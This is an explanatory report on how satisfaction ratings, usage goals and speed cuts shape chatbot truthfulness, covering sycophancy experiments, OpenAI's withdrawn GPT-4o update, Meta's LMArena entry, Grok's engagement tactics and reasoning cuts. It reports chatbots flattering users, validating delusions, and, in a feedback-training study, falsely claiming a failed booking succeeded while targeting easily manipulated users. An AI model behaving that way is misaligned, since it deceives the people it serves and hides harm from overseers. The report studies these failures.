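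The 800 people in the third experiment described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

In the three experiments, participants who received the approving replies rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right than those who received criticism. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Both effects were smallest in the live conversations.

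The satisfaction figures come from the preprint of the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), which covers 1,604 of these participants. In both the imagined disputes and the live conversations, people rated approving answers 9% higher for quality than critical ones, and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. They also trusted the approving model 6% to 9% more, depending on the experiment and the kind of trust.

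A 9% difference is modest. In the live conversations it was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, which implies that the critical chatbot still scored about 5. Many people evidently found its criticism useful. But a team comparing two versions of a chatbot will usually choose the higher-scoring one, and the formula above shows how training can enlarge a small difference.

Participants also didn't seem to recognise flattery when they received it. They described the approving chatbot as objective or fair about as often as they did the critical one. Users who see flattery as an impartial opinion have no reason to give it a lower rating.

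The critical chatbot in the live experiment wasn't necessarily the honest one, because it had instructions to find fault and some participants may have done nothing wrong. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, a position paper by Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), proposes that agreement should count as sycophancy only if it makes an answer less faithful to the evidence or leaves out a correction that the user needs. By that standard, some of the approving answers may have been fair. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer approval to blame, but it doesn't establish that they prefer flattery to honesty.

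The imagined disputes come closer to testing honesty, since the critical replies matched the judgement of outside readers. But a Reddit vote reflects opinion rather than verifiable fact. The experiments also recorded what people said they would do, and didn't check whether they later apologised or came back to the chatbot.

### How users rated real conversations

Anthropic has access to user ratings from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with its chatbot, Claude, that had what they call "disempowerment potential". These conversations could leave users with false beliefs, or involved users handing over moral judgements or personal decisions. The most common kind of severe case, which could distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations they examined. Most of the distortion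 came from sycophantic agreement, and outright fabrication was rare.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. A classifier identified the conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of harm. For every kind, these conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the sample as a whole.

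The pattern changed when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's advice. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them sometimes came back to say they regretted it, and these conversations had much lower ratings than average. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs still had above-average ratings. This may be because people can tell something went wrong when a message ends a relationship, but can come to believe in a conspiracy and feel only that they have learned something.

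This is the best evidence in these studies that users give lower ratings when they can see the harm. But the researchers often identified harmful actions by users' expressions of regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. Part of the difference therefore comes from how the researchers classified the conversations.

The data also can't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People choose whether to leave a rating, and each rating applies to a whole conversation, so a user may have given a high rating because of other parts of it. The researchers considered whether the subject of the conversation explained the higher ratings, but found a consistent pattern across subjects.

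Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model had the same bias as the users. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, such as requests to settle a moral question for the user, and generated 32 answers to each. They used best-of-N sampling, keeping the answer that scored highest on a preference model Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers did not change the share of harmful answers much.

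So raw thumbs-up clicks and a preference model trained for honesty can give different results. The model didn't inherit a strong preference for harmful answers, but it didn't reliably select against them. The prompts were deliberately unrepresentative, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Training on users' reactions

The studies discussed so far measure what people like or work out the consequences of an assumed preference. Two other studies trained models on users' reactions and recorded how the models' behaviour changed.

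In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on feedback from simulated users played by language models. They made some of these users easy to manipulate, so that deceptive or harmful answers could earn good ratings from them. The chatbots learned to exploit this. In one setting, a booking assistant learned to claim that it had made a booking when the booking had failed.

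The behaviour appeared even when only 2% of users were easy to manipulate. The chatbot learned to recognise those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else, so a check of a few hundred ordinary conversations could easily miss the problem, and the average rating would not reveal it. The researchers also tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out bad answers. These measures helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

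The researchers built the vulnerability into their simulated users, so the experiment can't show how common such people are or how much real users would reward deception. But it does show that a reward signal can produce deception without anybody asking for it, and that the harm may fall on a small group.

Meta's experiment with heart emojis, described earlier, involved real users and suggests the problem is smaller. The chatbot's misplaced goodbyes were a much milder fault than a false claim about a booking. But its helpfulness score fell further when Meta gave hearts more weight.

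We would expect this result if satisfaction and quality compete. Because Meta changed only the weight on hearts, it is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation in existing data. But the score that fell measured helpfulness, not truthfulness, and a chatbot can become less useful by chatting and saying goodbye without saying anything false. The two experiments show deception under artificial conditions and a loss of quality under real ones, but they don't show that real users got less truthful answers.

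### When ratings favour the truth

Ratings also reveal many real faults, such as answers that ignore the question, code that doesn't run and summaries that leave out the part the user wanted. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that chatbots should be designed around users' long-term well-being, but they accept that training on preferences works well when people can judge success immediately, as with following instructions, explaining something clearly and writing code that works. Similarly, users' reactions to code edits helped Cursor improve its coding model.

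Anderson and colleagues argue that the method fails when people ask chatbots about relationships and difficult decisions, because what they want to hear often differs from what would help them. Their paper includes no experiment, but the studies above mostly support this distinction. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with Claude that could mislead them, except where they had acted on the advice and regretted the result.

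Users also differ in what they want. Some complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made ChatGPT too flattering, and others that a later model seemed cold. An average satisfaction score hides this disagreement. When a team raises its score, its chatbot may be pleasing most users slightly while badly misleading a few, as the chatbots trained on simulated users did.

Whether ratings reward honesty seems to depend mainly on whether users can check the answer and whether they hope for a particular one. Someone who asks what year a treaty was signed, and has no guess of their own, has no reason to prefer a wrong year. If they can't check the answer, their rating is a poor measure of its accuracy, but it isn't biased towards error. Training on such ratings could still increase errors if it rewards a trait that makes models less accurate, as warmth did in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues.

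Users rate a false answer higher when they want to hear it and can't easily discover that it is wrong, as when someone mistakenly believes that they won an argument fairly or that a conspiracy explains their troubles. How much these ratings change a model depends on its training. They will change little if the company gives them a small weight and the original model almost always corrects the mistake. But even a slight preference for the false answer can make the model give it most of the time if the weight is large and the original model corrects the mistake only sometimes.

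The role of checking is the least directly supported part of this explanation, because none of the studies above asked people to rate the same answers with and without a way to verify them. If ratings of false answers fell sharply once people could look up the facts, companies could make their satisfaction scores more reliable by showing sources or asking for a rating later. If people still preferred agreement after seeing the evidence, teams would have to measure truthfulness separately.

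## How have satisfaction and usage figures influenced releases?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users so heavily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". This is the most detailed public case of a company choosing a model by users' reactions and getting a less honest one. OpenAI explained its mistakes in two posts, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

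### How OpenAI chose the flattering version

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the chatbot. Colleagues who were used to judging their work by impressive demonstrations asked why usage mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which people came back daily or weekly had become an important measure of success. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" that would compete with human interaction.

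According to OpenAI, the problem with the April update began in training, when engineers combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an answer that corrects the user earns 0.5 more reward than one that flatters them, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.2 in favour of flattery. Any one change leaves the correcting answer ahead by 0.3, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.1, so training starts to make flattery more common. A team that tests the changes one at a time would see only a slight deterioration from each, and only if it measured flattery.

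OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The employees gave a simpler explanation, that engineers had given too much weight to exchanges users had liked. Neither OpenAI nor the employees reported a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much it contributed.

A version that employees called HH clearly beat the other candidates in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But flattery can raise both figures, since users tend to rate an answer higher when it tells them what they want to hear. OpenAI later acknowledged that its A/B tests lacked the signals to reveal this.

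The offline evaluations looked good too, because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while. Researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but OpenAI had not made their work part of the launch process. OpenAI could have had a sycophancy test by then, since its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Even a bad result on OpenAI's hallucination and deception tests would probably not have stopped the update, since such results did not usually block a launch.

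The informal "vibe check" came closest to catching the fault. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that the team had felt HH was off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI, however, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. If so, managers discounted a vague unease. The failure was more serious if the employees are right, because managers then overruled a team that had identified the fault. The accounts could both be true, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not say when the team created the channel or whether the decision-makers read it.

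OpenAI then had to decide whether testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good test results. The company said it launched the update because of positive signals from users who had tried the model, and it later called this "the wrong call". The central claim, that user reactions outweighed the testers' doubts, therefore comes from OpenAI's own admission, while the name HH, the increase in daily returns and the Slack channel come from employees, most of them unnamed. Neither account identifies who made the final decision.

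### The complaints and the return to an earlier version

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It expected users to find the change subtle and said little about it, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the update had improved intelligence and personality.

Users complained at once. Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that they spent the weekend sharing examples of the chatbot's excessive enthusiasm. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the plan had potential. More worryingly, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the model endorsing harmful ideas, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model had fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a chatbot before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. It began withdrawing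 the update on Monday 28 April and finished about 24 hours later.

People could see one another's conversations, which is probably why the public noticed what the A/B test missed. Someone told that their own plan is brilliant may believe it, but will think less of the compliment after seeing the chatbot praise a plan for a soggy cereal cafe. Users also began to bait the chatbot into absurd answers, which isn't part of an A/B test.

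This kind of scrutiny works best when a fault is ridiculous. OpenAI went back to an update from late March, which employees called GG, but that version was also sycophantic. OpenAI described it as more balanced, and it may well have flattered users less than HH did. But Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had made the chatbot better at mathematics, science and coding.

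Training on users' choices between answers is a more likely cause of GG's flattery than the thumbs signal, which OpenAI described as an addition in the later update. People involved in training GPT-4o said in a Wall Street Journal article, republished in 2026 by the Greek newspaper To Vima, that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on their preferences. The same people said that colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily active users in 2024 and 2025.

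Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The Human Line Project, a support group, says that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it has collected involved GPT-4o. But we would expect many cases to involve the default model of the most popular chatbot even if it were no more harmful than others.

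### What OpenAI promised to change

In its first statement, OpenAI blamed the update on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would instead weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That change should help with faults that users eventually discover, but less with false beliefs that they keep. Some users stayed fond of GPT-4o for a long time, and when OpenAI replaced it in August 2025, the backlash was so strong that the company soon restored it for paying subscribers.

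In its second post, on 2 May, OpenAI made a more demanding promise. It said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before every launch, and would block a launch over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on rough measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, let volunteers try some models early and publish the known limitations of each update.

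Under this rule, the Model Behavior team's doubts could have stopped HH. But the post doesn't say how serious a problem must be to block a launch, or who decides when testers and managers disagree, so the same people could weigh the same evidence and launch again. The promise still gives outsiders a standard to check OpenAI's launches against, whether or not OpenAI has kept it.

### Usage goals after the update

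OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company wants to help users thrive and reach their goals. In August 2025 OpenAI said that spending less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. That standard would rule out rewarding long conversations for their own sake, but OpenAI also tracks return visits, and a chatbot can bring someone back every day by encouraging a delusion.

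OpenAI had some evidence that heavy use could accompany harm. In late 2024 its safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to survey more than 4,000 users and follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more, so this doesn't establish that heavy use harmed them. But a team still can't treat rising usage as proof that users are better off.

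OpenAI did release a safer model while watching these figures. GPT-5, which became the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could miss harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT team also found a significant improvement in simulated crises.

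However, some users found GPT-5 cold. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to staff about raising daily active users by 5%. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of the message from four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack. The message is stronger evidence than a recollection of a meeting because the reporters could quote it, but OpenAI has not confirmed it in its own posts on the subject.

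The message suggests that managers thought the less validating model was bad for business. It doesn't show that anyone weakened a safeguard to reach the 5% goal. OpenAI said an update that same month made ChatGPT better at recognising distress. Altman also said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Customers were given a choice of personalities, such as "candid" or "friendly". Users who want honest criticism can now ask for it, but those most attached to a validating chatbot may be the least likely to ask.

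Altman sent staff a "code red" memo in early December 2025, shortly after Google released a new version of its Gemini model. He wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalised, and delayed work on advertising and several other products, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday based on Wall Street Journal reporting. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that he was putting ChatGPT's mass popularity ahead of more distant research goals.

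The memo also called for "better use of user signals" and said that OpenAI should top LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, Tangermann interprets this as a decision to increase engagement even if the models become more sycophantic. The quoted words don't go that far. Better use of ratings could include discounting those that reward flattery, and OpenAI had said in August that it had changed how it used feedback. But by aiming to top a preference leaderboard, OpenAI is again relying on the kind of evidence that misled it in April.

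OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o in February 2026, although more than 20,000 people had signed petitions, many of them to save it. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. This is some evidence that safety can outweigh popularity at OpenAI, but the company gave up little by then, since only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day.

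Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that ChatGPT also missed a larger internal target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The claim again comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal. Altman and the finance chief, Sarah Friar, responded "This is ridiculous" in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*. But the rest of their statement was about buying computing power and didn't dispute the missed user target.

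In February 2026, Altman told employees that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month, according to CNA's *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports*. The Korean news report *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) says that OpenAI announced its billionth user on 31 July, seven months after the target date. These reports show that OpenAI wanted growth and watched it closely, but not whether staff released a less truthful model or skipped a test to get it.

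OpenAI's own publications still treat frequent use as a good sign. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often and for a broader range of tasks over time. Within the company, the emphasis may be moving to revenue. Another Korean report, *오픈AI 브록먼, “늘어나는 감시” 대비 주문…주간 이용자 12억 명보다 미래 매출 택했다* (송, 2026), describes a memo seen by CNBC in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, stressed future revenue over the number of weekly users. Revenue isn't necessarily a safer goal, because people will pay for a flattering model as well as return to one. Some subscribers wanted GPT-4o so much that OpenAI restored it.

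### Meta's entry on a preference leaderboard

In April 2025, the same month as the GPT-4o update, Meta published its Llama 4 models and entered a version tuned for users' preferences, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", on LMArena. The version it released to the public was different.

In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also tightened its rules. Meta's defence had some merit. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, and that the entry's name included "Experimental". But Meta had not said that the results did not apply to the model it was giving the public.

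LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the ranking. According to The Decoder (2025), the customised model consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The ordinary version ranked about 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Meta said it had tuned the experimental version for conversation.

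Selective reporting may also have raised scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta tested 27 anonymous models there in March 2025 alone. LMArena did not require companies to release or identify every model they tested. If 27 models are equally good and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will average about 20 points above the true value. A company that publishes only that score will seem to have made progress when it has made none.

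The comparisons recorded which answers people preferred, and the style of the winning answers doesn't show whether they were true. The case is therefore good evidence that a company will tune a model to win a preference contest, but weak evidence that this tuning makes models less truthful. Because Meta released a different version, the metric influenced the advertised ranking more than the product people received.

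### Time spent talking to Grok

Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that Elon Musk promoted a time metric, "user active seconds", at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The company did not reply to their questions. Musk had earlier published a similar measure, "user seconds", for his social network X. Fortune (2024) criticised that measure because nobody else used it and Musk had not defined it clearly.

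The reporters also obtained documents that show how xAI tried to prolong conversations. They verified source code from Grok's website that contained instructions for its AI companions, characters designed to act as friends or partners. One companion was instructed to be extremely jealous and to expect the user's undivided adoration. Another was told to introduce a fun question or a random story if the conversation stalled. xAI wrote these behaviors directly into the instructions, so they did not have to emerge from training on a reward signal.

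The evidence about safety work comes mostly from unnamed people. Two of them said that the team responsible for preventing major harms, such as help with cyberweapons, had only two or three members for most of 2025, while rivals' teams had dozens. Two said that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers that Grok's image tools could produce illegal sexual images. xAI still built those tools into X in December. The Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimates that Grok then made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to depict children.

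Downloads of Grok were 72% higher in early January than in the same period in December, and xAI later advertised for more safety staff. If the unnamed sources are right, this is a clearer case of a company neglecting safety while pursuing usage than anything reported about OpenAI. It is still hard to attribute this neglect to the metric itself, because xAI had promoted Grok as edgy and occasionally vulgar from the start, and Musk might have relaxed its limits even if nobody had measured usage in seconds.

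## What is lost when answers are made faster?

Companies can speed up a chatbot without changing its answers, for example by running it on better chips. They can also have the model think less, search less or write less, any of which can change the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both made changes of this kind between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, and gave different accounts of what their users wanted.

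### Where the waiting time goes

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A reasoning model writes a long passage of thinking before it starts on the answer. Suppose it produces 100 tokens a second and thinks for 3,000 tokens. The user then waits 30 seconds for the first word, and would wait only 10 if the company cut the thinking to 1,000 tokens. (These numbers are invented.)

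The model does much of its checking while the user waits for an answer. It can redo a calculation or detect a false assumption in the question. Searching adds more time because the model has to write a query, wait for the pages and read them, often more than once.

A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for dangerous content in the user's prompt or the chatbot's answer. If it reads the prompt before the chatbot starts, it adds its whole running time to the wait. Running it alongside the chatbot hides most of the delay but still uses computing power. Filtering answers is harder, because the company must either hold text back until the filter has read it or risk showing the user something it then has to delete. A half-second filter would hardly matter after 30 seconds of thinking, but it would double the wait for a model that normally starts answering in half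 a second. Teams are therefore most tempted to drop filters from their fastest models.

Some designs shorten the wait for an answer without reducing how long the model thinks. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6, which became available in ChatGPT in October 2026, can begin answering while it is still thinking or using tools, and add findings later. Users may read the opening and leave before the model has finished checking it.

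### Does more reasoning mean fewer false statements?

Web search seems to help a great deal on difficult questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. Outside programming, the models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and an automated judge looked up the source to check whether it existed and supported the claim. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it.

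These rates are much higher than users would see in everyday conversation, because the researchers chose obscure subjects and also counted a claim as a hallucination if the cited source didn't support it. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators 87.9% of the time on whether a source supported a claim. Disagreement at that rate is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 percentage points.

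Fan and colleagues found that turning on a model's thinking reduced hallucinations, but that more reasoning effort did not necessarily reduce them further.

*HalluWorld* (2026) is a benchmark that compares models' answers with an artificial world whose facts are known. On this benchmark, even the first step up in reasoning made no difference. The table shows the share of hallucinated answers at each level of reasoning, for all questions and for questions about causes.

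| Reasoning | GPT-5.5, all questions | GPT-5.5, causes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, all questions | Claude Sonnet 4.6, causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 24.5% | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Low | 5.0% | 25.9% | 8.1% | 25.0% |
| Medium | 5.0% | 25.3% | 7.7% | 24.0% |
| High | 4.8% | 24.7% | 8.0% | 25.9% |
| Maximum | not given | not given | 8.1% | 27.1% |

GPT-5.5 did no better with high reasoning than with none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did slightly worse overall with more reasoning and clearly worse on questions about causes, where its error rate rose by more than 7 percentage points between no reasoning and the maximum. On questions about what was perceptible in the world, its error rate fell from 2.8% to 1.0% at the high setting, but most of that gain disappeared at the maximum.

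Comparisons between different models are more favourable to reasoning. The University of Hong Kong ranked 37 models and found reasoning models better at avoiding hallucinations than general-purpose ones. But the two kinds of model also differ in training and often in age, so a ranking can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

In tests by the French company Giskard, reasoning models were better at rejecting a false claim when the user stated it outright, but they had no statistical advantage when the question only implied it (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*).

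A plausible explanation is that thinking helps a model use facts it learned in training but can't supply ones it didn't. A longer chain of reasoning also has more steps that could be wrong. If so, how much accuracy a faster answer loses depends on what the company cuts. Answering an obscure legal question without a search could double the number of unsupported claims, while reducing thinking from high to medium might not add any. A company can find out only by testing its own model on the questions its users ask.

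### Short answers and false premises

Asking for short answers is another way to save time and money, since each token takes time to generate. The main evidence that this makes models less truthful comes from the first version of Giskard's benchmark, *Phare*. Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) turned stories from satirical websites into serious questions in English, French and Spanish. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National won the elections. No such plan existed, but one model answered Italy and described a confidential agreement between the French and Italian governments.

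The researchers gave 17 models 876 of these prompts, of which 446 included an instruction to answer briefly (such as "in a few words") and 430 did not mention length. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were also among the models tested, judged all the answers by majority vote, including their own. Eleven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Mistral Large, were significantly worse at resisting the false stories when told to be brief, and the largest drop was 20%. The difference was not significant for some others, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

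Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, explains the result by noting that a good rebuttal takes more than a few words. A model has to point out the false premise, say why it is wrong and give the correct information. Dora says companies often ask for short answers to reduce waiting time and cost, and warns that they should test how this affects accuracy.

The explanation is incomplete, because the judges also accepted answers that only denied knowledge of the event, and "I'm not aware of any such plan" is shorter than the invented story about Italy. A request for a few words may lead the model to treat the question as having a simple factual answer, making it less likely to question the premise. If so, a company might keep answers short and still avoid the problem by telling the model to point out false premises, but *Phare* didn't test such an instruction.

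The study is also narrow. Its prompts were designed to mislead, it left out reasoning models, and all the models it tested are now old. The second version added reasoning models, but Berenstein reports no new results on brevity.

A later experiment appears to support the opposite conclusion. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, tested 31 models on 1,485 standard problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these. When Hakim limited answers to 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension, the large models' accuracy on the 115 problems rose by 26 percentage points, while the small models' accuracy fell by 3.

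Hakim concludes that answering at length leads large models into errors. But the 115 problems were the ones on which large models had done unusually badly, so almost any change to the instructions had more room to help than to harm. The experiment doesn't show how brevity would affect answers to the other 1,370. On the reading questions, where the model has to combine several sentences of a passage, the length limit didn't narrow the gap between large and small models.

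The two findings are compatible. A long explanation doesn't improve the answer to a sum the model has already solved, but correcting a false premise requires adding something the user did not ask for. Chatbots get both kinds of question, and companies are still adjusting how long the answers are. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a May update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, that aimed for "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". OpenAI presented this as a change to style and readability, and it does not necessarily make the model less truthful. But *Phare* gives a good reason to test a model on questions with false premises before and after such a change.

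### ChatGPT's router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT gained a router, a program that decides which model should answer each question. Fortune (2025) describes it as switching to deeper reasoning behind the scenes when needed. Most users don't know that a chatbot has several models behind it, let alone which one suits their question. OpenAI soon added manual controls, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quotes Altman's prediction that "most users will want Auto".

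The router increased the use of reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said that use had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching between models for free users and for those on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it did this "to maximize choice". This reason is weak, because OpenAI could have offered more choice by keeping the automatic option alongside the manual one.

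The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, gives two other explanations. OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced daily active users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. The rollback came two months after managers had set their goal of 5% more daily users. If the source is right, OpenAI withdrew slower and often better answers from hundreds of millions of people because daily use had fallen. But this claim comes from one unnamed source, and OpenAI has published no figures on the router's effect.

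Cost probably mattered too. *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, from Gizmodo, treats it as the main motive, though OpenAI had not replied to Gizmodo's questions. If, hypothetically, a reasoning answer cost ten times as much as a fast one, raising the share of reasoning answers from 1% to 7% would increase the average cost of an answer by about half.

Cost would also help explain why OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who have to wait for reasoning models too but pay for them. Or subscribers may ask harder questions and be more willing to wait. The public evidence can't separate cost from speed as a motive, and either would have been enough to make the fast model attractive.

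OpenAI said GPT-5.2 Instant was clearly better than its predecessor at answering information-seeking questions, and Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the company presented a later default, GPT-5.5 Instant, as more accurate too. To measure how many more false answers free users received, OpenAI would have to compare the fast model with the reasoning model on the questions that the router would have sent to the reasoning model, and it has not published that comparison.

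As a safety measure, the router also sent conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which handled them better. On 3 October, OpenAI updated its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, and said that it now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. The router then began sending them to the fast model so that people would get help more quickly. Gizmodo and The Decoder both describe the December change as the end of this protection, but OpenAI had already changed it in October.

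A shorter wait may be a benefit here, since someone in crisis may not stay for a slow answer. The safety of the change depends on whether the two models performed equally well. OpenAI claims they did, but the release notes give no test results to support this.

OpenAI also reduced the time its reasoning model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, spent thinking. On 10 January 2026 it lowered the "Standard" and "Light" settings because "users prefer faster responses", and on 3 February it made another small cut to Standard. The January change also lowered "Extended", the longest of these settings, by mistake. OpenAI corrected this on 4 February, so for 25 days people who chose Extended got less thinking time than they had selected.

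### Claude Code's three changes

In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes. Two of them, the lower default effort and the bug that made the assistant forgetful, came up earlier as examples of how slowly teams learn of errors. The third was a limit on the length of the assistant's messages.

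Tests of the lower effort setting detected a loss, but Anthropic accepted it to shorten waits and make users' allowances last longer, since thinking uses them up. A message in the program explained the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic later called the decision "the wrong tradeoff", so the mistake was in judging how much users would mind.

The bug came from an attempt to reduce the processing needed to resume old sessions. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier thinking in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recent conversations so that the model can continue without reprocessing them. After an hour of inactivity, the cached copy is usually gone and the whole conversation has to be processed again. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old thinking once, at that point, so that there would be less text to process.

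Because of a programming error, the deletion recurred on every later turn. The model kept working without a record of its reasons for most of what it had done, so it repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The change was meant to save time and money, but it may have used more of both for some users, because the constant deletions also made the cache useless. That is probably why those users ran through their allowances faster than expected.

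Human and automated reviewers, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own staff all missed this bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a quick test doesn't include an hour's pause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, and one of them hid it in most of the sessions where staff might have seen it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code along with the related code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

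Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, was wordy, so on 16 April the company told the assistant to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions line by line and ran a wider set of tests. On one of these tests, the word limits lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April.

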